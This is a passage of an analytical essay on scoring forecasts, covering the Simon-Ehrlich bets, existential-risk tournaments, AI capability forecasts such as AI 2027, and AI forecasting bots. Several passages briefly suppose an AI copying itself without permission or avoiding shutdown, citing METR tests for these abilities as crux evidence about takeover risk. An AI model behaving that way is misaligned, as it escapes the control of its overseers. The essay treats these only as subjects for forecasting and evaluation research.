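In *Luck or skill?* (2010), Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski reran the bet for all 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them, with an average gain of 12.8%. The decade he bet on was among his 15 worst, and his best would have been 1998 to 2008. In a 2009 draft that used prices up to 2007, Kiel and colleagues had found that he would have won 61.2% of the bets.

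But the 99 periods overlap. The period starting in 1900 shares nine of its ten years with the one starting in 1901, so the data contain only about ten separate decades. A fair coin tossed ten times lands heads at least six times in 38% of cases, so Ehrlich's majority could easily be chance. Simon won five out of ten in an earlier count by whole decades, which Kiel and colleagues cite.

The terms also slightly favoured Ehrlich. Suppose $200 worth of one metal doubles in price and $200 worth of another halves. The pair is then worth $500, so Ehrlich is ahead by $100, although one price rose by the same factor as the other fell. Metal prices swing widely, so he could expect to win fairly often even without an upward trend.

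Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treat the bet as a short sale, a trade that profits if a price falls, with Simon in effect shorting Ehrlich's metals. According to *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022), which summarises their simulation, Simon would win only 37% of the time if the two men repeated the bet. He took an unnecessary risk by letting Ehrlich pick a few materials, because five prices can rise by luck while most others fall. Betting on as many materials as possible would have been safer. Ehrlich could also have chosen better with what he knew in 1980, though spreading his money more widely would only have reduced his loss in that decade.

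The evidence for Simon's view is stronger over a century than over the decade of the bet he won. Our World in Data finds that the real prices of the five metals are not much different from those in 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper each year and 250 times as much nickel. Both men were arguing about the long run, and over ten years a recession or a cartel can move prices more than scarcity does. The price of tin, for instance, crashed in 1985 when an international agreement propping it up collapsed.

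The bet was easy to settle because anyone could look up the prices, but those prices were a poor proxy for what was in dispute. Ehrlich was famous for predicting famine, and the price of tungsten has little to do with whether people have enough to eat. An auditor who prefers forecasts that are easy to settle can make the same mistake.

Losing didn't change Ehrlich's mind at the time. In a newspaper column, Donella Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, quoted him comparing Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that things are going well so far. Meadows found the same stubbornness on the other side. After losing $100 to James Hansen, who had bet on a record warm year, the climatologist Hugh Ellsaesser said Hansen had "lucked out". Ehrlich later conceded to his friend at Legal Planet that in 1980 he hadn't known enough economics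 to see how markets could push commodity prices down.

### The rematch

In May 1995 Simon challenged environmentalists to bet that any trend in "material human welfare" would get worse. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider responded by offering to bet $1,000 on each of 15 current trends, according to The Scientist. Their predictions for 2004 included a warmer world, less cropland per person, more deaths from AIDS and a wider gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity.

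Simon refused, comparing the offer to a bet on the Olympics in which his opponents would wager on the state of the track but not on the athletes' performances. In *Care to Wager Again?*, Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021) worked out how the bets would have turned out. According to their results, as quoted in the economist Bryan Caplan's blog post *Truth Serum* (Bet On It), Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven of the bets and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. Simon would have been about $10,000 worse off. With later data, Ehrlich and Schneider win nine and Simon three, with three still uncertain. The count changed partly because AIDS deaths rose as predicted and then fell steeply.

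Desrochers and colleagues also checked the measures Simon said he would have accepted, and found that he would have lost only on skin cancer. Life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 68.7 in 2004, and the supply of food and fish per person increased. They conclude from these results and the mixed later record of the 15 trends that his optimism was "largely validated".

That is fair as a judgement on human welfare up to now, but less convincing about the future, because a rise in carbon dioxide can do most of its damage decades later, as in Ehrlich's joke about the falling man. Legal Planet adds that market prices don't reflect the loss of clean air or a stable climate, because these are public goods that nobody buys or sells. But several of the 15 trends would have continued even if Simon was right about everything. For example, a growing population has less cropland per person however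 well it eats. Each side had proposed measures on which it expected to win, and a bet is informative only if the two theories predict different results.

Caplan is more hopeful, concluding that the mere prospect of a bet improves people's thinking. He notes that Ehrlich, who had once given even odds on the end of England, offered 15 "mild-mannered claims" when his own money was at stake. But the prospect of a bet may just have led Ehrlich to choose safer claims. None of the 15 was a forecast of mass starvation, so the offer doesn't show what odds he would have given on one. The Ehrlichs came to regard bets as "a poor way to settle disputes about the human future" (quoted in Econlib, 2008).

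### A million casualties

Unlike the bet on metals, a bet between the cosmologist Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker was directly about a catastrophe, but its result depended on a fact that investigators could not establish. In 2002 Rees predicted that by 2020 "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event. He expected advances in biotechnology to enable many people to cause such an event, any one of whom might be malicious or careless. Pinker, who argues that the world has become much safer than people think, took the other side in 2017.

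Two years later COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, a city with a laboratory that studies bat coronaviruses. By the end of September 2020 the official death toll had passed a million, the number in Rees's forecast, with three months left before the deadline. Rees should win the bet if the virus escaped from a laboratory, since that would be a bioerror, and Pinker should win if it passed to people from a wild or farmed animal.

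Official bodies have disagreed about the origin. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence. That June an advisory group to the World Health Organization said that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal source, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak without information that China had not provided. The two men could hardly have foreseen this exact problem, but they could have planned for a dispute about the cause. They could have agreed, for example, that a named panel would estimate the probability of each cause and divide the stake accordingly. If the panel had put the chance of a laboratory leak at 30%, Rees would have received 30% of the money.

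### Bets on extinction

If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to pay or collect on a bet, so a pessimist who accepts an ordinary bet on extinction can only lose money. Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided this problem in 2017 by having the optimist pay first. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

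This solves the problem of collecting, but it turns the bet into a loan that extinction would cancel. Doubling the money over 13 years means paying interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone with no fear of AI would gain by taking Caplan's $100 if their bank charged a higher rate, so accepting the terms doesn't prove much about a person's beliefs. The lender also has to trust that someone who expects the world to end will keep enough money to repay the loan.

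The method works better for some forecasts than for others. If a loan is cancelled by a disaster with probability *p*, a lender who would otherwise want $1 back must ask for

1 / (1 − *p*)

to break even. For Hubinger's 10% over ten years this is $1.11, which adds only about 1.1 percentage points to the yearly interest rate. The difference between a good and a bad credit record could easily hide that. For a 20% chance within one year, the figure that Shlegeris gave for his broader disaster, the extra interest would be 25%. A person who accepted such a loan when cheaper credit was available would be giving strong evidence of sincere alarm.

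Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish have extended this reasoning to whole economies. They argue that real interest rates should rise if investors come to expect either extinction or AI that makes everyone rich, because in both cases people would have less reason to save. A high rate therefore would not show which outcome investors expected.

Opponents can instead bet on something that would happen well before extinction, such as an AI system copying itself to other computers without permission. Either side could then collect if it won, but they would have to agree on how strongly the earlier event bears on the risk of extinction, and Simon and Ehrlich never reached that kind of agreement about cropland.

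### Collections of failures

Most forecasters never bet, so critics have to search for their old statements. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) website lists dated forecasts about human-level AI, superintelligence and the effects of AI on jobs and society. Its founder, Patrick Grady, writes that the purpose is "neither ridicule nor vindication" (statement reproduced in The Living Library's *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions*).

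The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions' *Methodology & scope* sets out four conditions for an entry. The forecaster must have had an identifiable role in AI, the forecast must name a year or short period, and the quotation must have a reliable source. Fourth, if the forecast's date has passed, events must have proved it wrong or its author must have withdrawn it. The archive can list a prominent forecast as open if its date is still to come.

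A correct forecast whose date has passed therefore cannot enter the archive, which labels entries only "closed (falsified)" or "open". Of the first 19 entries, 17 are closed and two are open. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the archive, because under these rules it could list a hundred failures and no successes even if AI researchers had made a thousand dated forecasts and 900 had come true.

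There is also no matching list of forecasts that were too cautious. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs of the time, guessed that a computer might need ten more years to beat a top player, but DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in two. A similar list, Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), has 23 failures and includes one pessimist, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, as a counterexample. Researchers who scored recent forecasts of AI capability found most of them too cautious, but readers of such lists could easily conclude that AI always arrives late.

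The gradings in Grady's archive are also uneven. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years. The archive counts this as false because the number of American radiologists has grown, but Hinton was predicting skill, not employment. The archive lists a 2021 deadline for Andrew Ng's forecast, but Ng said "now or in the near future". According to another version of Keenable's list, Marvin Minsky later disputed a magazine quotation attributed to him, and a forecast by Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, was a statement of probability, not a promise.

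The archive is limited evidence against catastrophic forecasts, because only one of those 17 failures, the writer Vernor Vinge's prediction that the human era would end soon after 2023, predicted a disaster. Most of the others were hopes, such as Minsky's expectation that researchers would largely solve the problem of AI within a generation. The failures are evidence of overconfidence about the pace of progress, but they don't show how often people have exaggerated the harm.

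The open entries may prove more useful than the closed ones. Grady recorded them before anyone knew the outcome, so hindsight did not influence his choice of entries. If he keeps the ones that come true and labels them correct, the archive will slowly become a fair sample.

### An institute looks back

Institutions that publish forecasts could keep such records on themselves. *What we got wrong*, written around 2019 at the European Union Institute for Security Studies, is a rare attempt, though most of the errors it discusses are other people's. It names six causes of error: assuming the future will resemble the present, extending a trend in a straight line, assuming a new thing must replace an old one, letting fear or hope decide the forecast, lacking information, and policy changes that prevent the predicted event.

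*What we got wrong* comes closest to self-criticism when it discusses *Global Trends 2030*, a report that the institute published in 2012. The report predicted that conditions would favour democracy and that the spread of human rights would make the use of force less legitimate. It was written soon after the Arab Spring, and the review attributes the report's mistakes to hope. The review describes another prediction, that people would feel part of a global community, as impossible to verify.

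The review deliberately leaves out events that forecasters missed, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. This is a serious gap for catastrophic forecasts, because a study that counts false alarms but not misses will make forecasters look too fearful, however carefully it handles each case. The review also treats the fear that nuclear war would wipe out humanity as an error, although no such war has taken place to test it.

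The review also gets some facts wrong. It gives Ehrlich's name as "Ehrlicher" and quotes *The Limits to Growth* as predicting a collapse before 2010, a date that isn't in the book. That misquotation makes an undecided forecast look like a failed one. The review itself makes a doubtful forecast, that translation will "always require input from a human translator".

More usefully, the review has a separate category for "successful warnings", forecasts that did not come true because people acted on them. Its examples are the year 2000 bug, acid rain, the ozone layer and HIV. But it offers no test for what belongs in the category, even though people still dispute the year 2000 case. It recommends that institutions score their own statements regularly and without shaming anyone, since people who expect humiliation will stop making clear predictions. This is sensible, but an institution that chooses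 which of its forecasts to score can avoid humiliation just as well by choosing harmless ones.

### A minimum design for a fair audit

An auditor should therefore start from a complete list, such as every dated forecast about AI that a given group published in a given period, whether alarming or reassuring. This is laborious but possible. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, divided the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 into 105 statements and had volunteers grade them. The volunteers judged more than half plainly false. Because Armstrong had not picked the statements for being wrong, that share is some evidence of how accurate Kurzweil was.

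The criteria have to be in writing before the deadline. They should name the event, the date, the data source and the person who will decide, and say what happens if the facts stay in dispute. The person who decides should not be the forecaster or a known opponent. For each forecast, the auditor should also note how closely the measured event is connected with the harm people fear, or the audit will repeat the mistake of the metals bet.

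Each forecast needs a probability, recorded in the forecaster's own words. If a forecaster said only "high risk", the auditor should list the forecast as unscorable rather than guess a number. Publishing the share of unscorable forecasts would put some pressure on forecasters who prefer to be vague.

Scores mean little without a comparison forecaster, usually a simple rule that needs no expertise. If both are marked by the Brier score, the usual measure is

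skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ comparison's score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one who does no better than the rule has a skill of 0. In their proposed rematch, Ehrlich and Schneider predicted only that 15 existing trends would continue. They would have won eleven of the twelve decided bets, but a rule that always expects trends to continue would have won the same eleven. If they had been equally confident in each bet, their skill would have been zero.

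Audits should put averted harm in a separate category with strict criteria, because forecasters whose predictions fail have an incentive to claim that precautions prevented the disaster. Forecasters should state beforehand how much they expect a particular precaution to lower the probability of the disaster. Afterwards, the auditor should ask for proof that people took the precaution and evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Where that evidence is weak, the auditor can publish the forecaster's score twice, once with the disputed cases counted as false alarms and once with them left out.

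## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels on existential risk and AI

Tournament organisers can write their own questions, fix the resolution rules in advance and ask people who disagree the same questions, whereas an auditor working from old books and interviews can score only the forecasts that people happened to make. The psychologist Philip Tetlock used tournaments to find "superforecasters", people who have proved unusually accurate on questions that resolve within about two years. In 2022 his research team asked some of them about human extinction.

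### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Bridget Williams, who helped write up the results, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the 169 participants. The 172 questions covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, with forecast dates from 2024 to 2100.

Participants forecast first alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The institute paid for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, so for questions about dates after 2030 the institute rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

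A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The other two come from a summary by Rose Hadshar, and the experts in those rows are AI specialists.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
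|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts gave extinction by AI a probability eight times as high as the superforecasters did. The two groups were closest on nuclear war. Superforecasters thought it almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share, despite the superforecasters' low estimates of its risk.

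The experts' median forecasts partly reflect who was willing to take part. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated preventing human extinction as a priority. Half of the experts dropped out, but only a fifth of the superforecasters did. Specialists who found extinction too far-fetched to spend months on probably never joined or soon left, which would have raised the experts' medians.

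People who gave AI a high risk also tended to give high risks for pandemics and nuclear war. This is some evidence that certain people lean towards alarm whatever the subject, and equally good evidence that others lean towards calm. We can't tell from the correlation which group is closer to the truth.

The wording of the question also strongly affected the public's estimates. In a separate survey, people asked for odds ("1 in…") gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people asked for percentages. An employee of the institute thought tournament participants were probably less affected because they are more used to probabilities, but had no measurements to show it.

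Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite rewards for good arguments. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because a forecast about 2100 carries little risk of embarrassment. They also note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This fits their suspicion, but the same pattern would appear if the danger really were decades away.

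Some participants blamed the format. They had exchanged written comments with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the arguments in the meantime.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive format called an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It brought together 11 people who thought AI very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who thought the danger serious, according to its 2024 report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by other effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

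For eight weeks the sceptics and worriers read background papers, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worrier 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worriers' fell from 25% to 20%, which narrowed the gap from 250-fold to 167-fold. Many participants did not attribute even this narrowing to the project's arguments. Each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining disagreement.

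The groups also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would alarm the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration, while its absence by 2030 would reassure the worriers.

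Yet on average the answer should close only 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical sceptic and a typical worrier. Halving the gap would take about ten equally useful questions, and more if their answers overlapped. Progress in AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, did not appear to be strong cruxes.

The groups agreed on more than is apparent from their headline figures. Sceptics gave a 90% chance and worriers an 88% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically important fields. Sceptics gave a 30% chance and worriers a 40% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, for example by causing extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery.

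Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median worrier expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different reference classes. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while worriers started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on their continents.

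Both groups would find a change of mind among their peers one of the most informative signs. Following peers is sensible if they have evidence of their own, but if they are all waiting for one another, the group can stay wrong indefinitely, as in the cascades Kuran and Sunstein describe.

One reader of the results argued that if a long argument doesn't persuade clever people with good forecasting records, the argument is probably weak. The reader added that superforecasters have little to lose by conceding, while people who work on AI safety would have to accept that their work matters less than they thought. The point about motives is fair, but superforecasters earned their records on short-range questions about politics and economics, and the first results from the 2022 tournament suggest that those records are a poor guide to how well they forecast AI.

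### Thirty-eight resolved questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
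| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. A reader who found the two groups' views equally credible in 2022 should now favour the experts' view by almost 4 to 1 on the Olympiad result alone. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives 65 to 1, but multiplying them is valid only if the results were independent, and the same general progress in language models lay behind all four.

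Both groups, by contrast, overestimated progress on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

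Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and another that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

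The institute explains that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and simple rules work well for such questions. Most questions about catastrophe are of the same kind.

### Accuracy today and risk in 2100

The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

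This result limits what any audit can do. People audit old forecasts to learn whom to believe about questions that are still open, which works only if accurate forecasters tend to lean one way on those questions. In the tournament they didn't, so someone who used the 38 answers to pick out the most accurate quarter of participants would have learned almost nothing about whether to expect extinction. A complete list of forecasts and written criteria would make the accuracy scores fairer, but no improvement in scoring can create a connection between accuracy and views on extinction if none exists.

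The connection might exist but be too weak for this study to detect. Suppose the correlation between forecasting skill and lower estimates of extinction risk is 0.3, and luck accounts for three-quarters of the variation in forecasters' scores. The measured correlation would then be only about 0.15, and a study of 169 people would fail to detect it about half the time. Scoring forecasters on more resolved questions would reduce the share of variation due to luck.

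Skill at forecasting benchmark scores may also fail to carry over to forecasting extinction. People can forecast a score two years ahead mostly by judging how far a trend will run, but to forecast extinction they have to judge what aims a future AI will have and whether anyone could stop it.

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across the board, exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so the answer could provide some evidence about which group better understands the pace of AI. The 2030 results will provide much less evidence about harm, because even the experts gave an AI catastrophe by then only a 0.35% chance. For a catastrophe by 2050, the experts gave a 5% chance and the superforecasters 0.73%. If none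 happens by 2050, a reader who started out undecided between those two figures should be only 51% confident in the superforecasters' figure.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Participants last revised their forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they could not have known how much attention and money AI was about to receive. Later forecasters had more information. In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters over three years.

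*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first report, found that the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carried a $1 million prize. Most of the forecasts were for much slower progress than the heads of AI companies were predicting.

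OpenAI's AI agents solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, and the company published their computer-checked proof in September 2026 ("Why would you ruin your career?", Live Science, September 2026). The panel had given such a result a 60% chance within fifteen years, and it came in less than one. Other forecasters had expected it even less. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for a result of this kind. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters still gave it only a 5% chance of happening that year.

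Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on AI risk. His article compares 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
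| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress most, and that experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. So despite their commercial interest in sounding optimistic, they predicted the pace of AI no less accurately than people without that interest.

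Todd chose which forecasts to show, and forecasts that proved too slow make someone who had warned that AI was advancing fast look good. A survey of forecasts for 2025 had more mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median respondent expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of that year, and the actual score was 40.7%. Respondents expected 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, where the result was 72.6%, and 88% on a widely used programming test, where the best score was 81%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that respondents underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. People who follow AI closely can apparently forecast its test scores fairly well a year ahead.

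The revenue comparison needs a correction because OpenAI's revenue was reportedly $20 billion lower than earlier figures had suggested, as AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a log of news that bears on AI forecasts, noted in October. According to Axios's sources in "OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported" (October 2026), the earlier figure of $70 billion counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic's figures do. If Todd's July total of $100 billion was overstated by the same amount, the true figure was nearer $80 billion, and the companies had not yet passed the superforecasters' $90 billion.

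They had passed it by the autumn. "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating..." (Fortune, December 2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion in September, bringing the total to about $115 billion. The superforecasters were still too cautious, although by less than Todd's table implies. Anthropic's figure would also be lower if it excluded its partners' share of the revenue. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 now looks much too high.

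Mistakes in reporting can also distort a panel's results before anyone scores them. One question described in the Forecasting Research Institute's post *Introducing LEAP* asked panellists what share of their colleagues would later choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of events. The institute at first presented the answers as the probability of each scenario. But a panellist who was sure that a quarter of the others would choose "rapid" would answer 25% even if they thought rapid progress almost impossible. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected both the post and its report.

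### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than nearly all of these forecasters, and its record is among the best. Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace by comparing how far each measure had moved with how far the scenario predicted it would move. For example, the scenario predicted that the top score on the programming test would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

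The overall grade depends on how the grader combines the measures. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and a simple average of all 15 gives 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions first so that computing power would not dominate, which produced the lower figure. They also disclosed an error in one of their original graphs. Progress in the length of coding task that AI systems could complete was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line they had published. They deserve credit for reporting both comparisons and leading with a harsh overall grade, since people who grade themselves have reason to prefer the kinder number.

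By August 2026, events had moved closer to the scenario. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. Their forecasts still differed widely on when an AI would be so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose AI help with coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was November 2027. Eli Lifland's was January 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would come after 2070.

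Three months later they changed their minds again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution to AI research five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even under the most aggressive version of their model, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They therefore now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027. However, they relied heavily on a single estimate, and METR said it would not be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical pace.

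These audits mostly found that the people who expected AI to advance quickly were more accurate. Since 2022, dismissing a forecast of AI capability merely because it sounded extreme would have been wrong more often than right.

### Harm forecasts are still untested

None of these results shows that AI will kill anyone, because Todd, the panel and the AI Futures Project could score only test results, revenue, computing power and use at work. The closest *AI 2027* came to forecasting harm in 2025 was a reassuring prediction that AI products would no longer cause incidents as extreme as some in 2023 and 2024. Lifland and Kokotajlo concede that Grok's "MechaHitler" episode may have proved this wrong, but an offensive chatbot tells us little about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

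The effects of AI on society have so far been less surprising than its abilities. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large changes in economic output or employment by now, and he finds that none has occurred. AI went from failing most FrontierMath problems to solving nearly all of them while the economy changed little. Someone who had used the same capability forecasts to predict mass unemployment would so far have been wrong about the harm, despite being right about the capability.

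Fast progress should still make some people more worried, because many low estimates of risk by 2100 depend partly on powerful AI being far away. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters who replied raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median fell from almost nine times the superforecasters' to six times, so most of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed that AGI was coming soon.

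In the adversarial collaboration, both sides thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100. They disagreed about how such an AI would behave and how people would respond, and a mathematics score is little evidence about either. METR's tests for self-copying and resistance to shutdown are more relevant, since they measure behaviour that a takeover would require. Auditors interested in harm would learn more from forecasts of results like these than from further forecasts of benchmark scores.

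### When forecasts become cheap

AI systems may soon produce most forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by 20 points per question. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that their lead had fallen to 0.26 points, a difference that chance could easily explain.

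The best people may still be slightly ahead. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, and a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind. But the bots have clearly improved. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he now thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters, a year after writing that they couldn't compete. He also cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which announced in July that AI had probably matched skilled humans on ForecastBench, the institute's own test.

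Several of the people judging this contest have a stake in it. Robert de Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, accuses the institute in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* of oversimplifying an earlier survey on when AI would beat superforecasters. The Metaculus scores are better evidence than either side's opinion.

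Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, as Alexander points out, while an AI system can answer at once for very little money. An auditor could use one to make a comparison forecast for every dated prediction on the day it appears, and could then tell much more easily whether a famous forecaster had done better than an informed outsider. Governments could also afford to ask hundreds of conditional questions about a policy's likely effects, the kind that Sarma and colleagues wanted forecasters to answer.

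About a year before Alexander wrote, however, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Even an accurate answer to a conditional question may not show whether a policy helps. Suppose an AI system gives a higher chance of catastrophe if companies adopt Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait between models than if they don't. The wait might still reduce the danger, because companies would be most likely to adopt it after something frightened them. To learn whether a policy helps, a forecaster has to account for whatever would lead people to adopt it.

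Researchers at the institute are studying this problem with *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see the effect, then check whether an AI system predicted it. It is uncertain how far success in the game would carry over to real policies.

AI systems have also underestimated AI, as human forecasters have, and Alexander counts them among the forecasters who saw so little chance of a Millennium Prize solution in 2026. Auditors can't easily test today's systems on old alarms such as Ehrlich's, because their training text includes what happened next. The systems' good scores come from questions about elections, prices and other events that resolve within months. Getting an estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 costs less from an AI system than from a superforecaster, but neither has a track record on questions of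 that kind.

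## Calibration requirements and the proofs that limit them

A calibration requirement would make forecasters, human or machine, build a track record of scored probabilities before anyone relied on them. The requirement is worth having only if it identifies good forecasters or helps people become better ones. There is good evidence that people can learn to make better forecasts of events a few months away.

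### An hour of training

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a tournament in which five university teams competed to forecast world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014) describes experiments that Mellers, Ungar and colleagues ran during the first two years of their entry, the Good Judgment Project. Participants answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to take a 45-minute lesson on looking for similar past cases, averaging several estimates and guarding against overconfidence. They also randomly assigned participants to work alone or in teams of up to 25.

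The table gives average scores from the first year. The project used the original form of the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2, so answering 50% to a yes-or-no question gives a score of 0.5.

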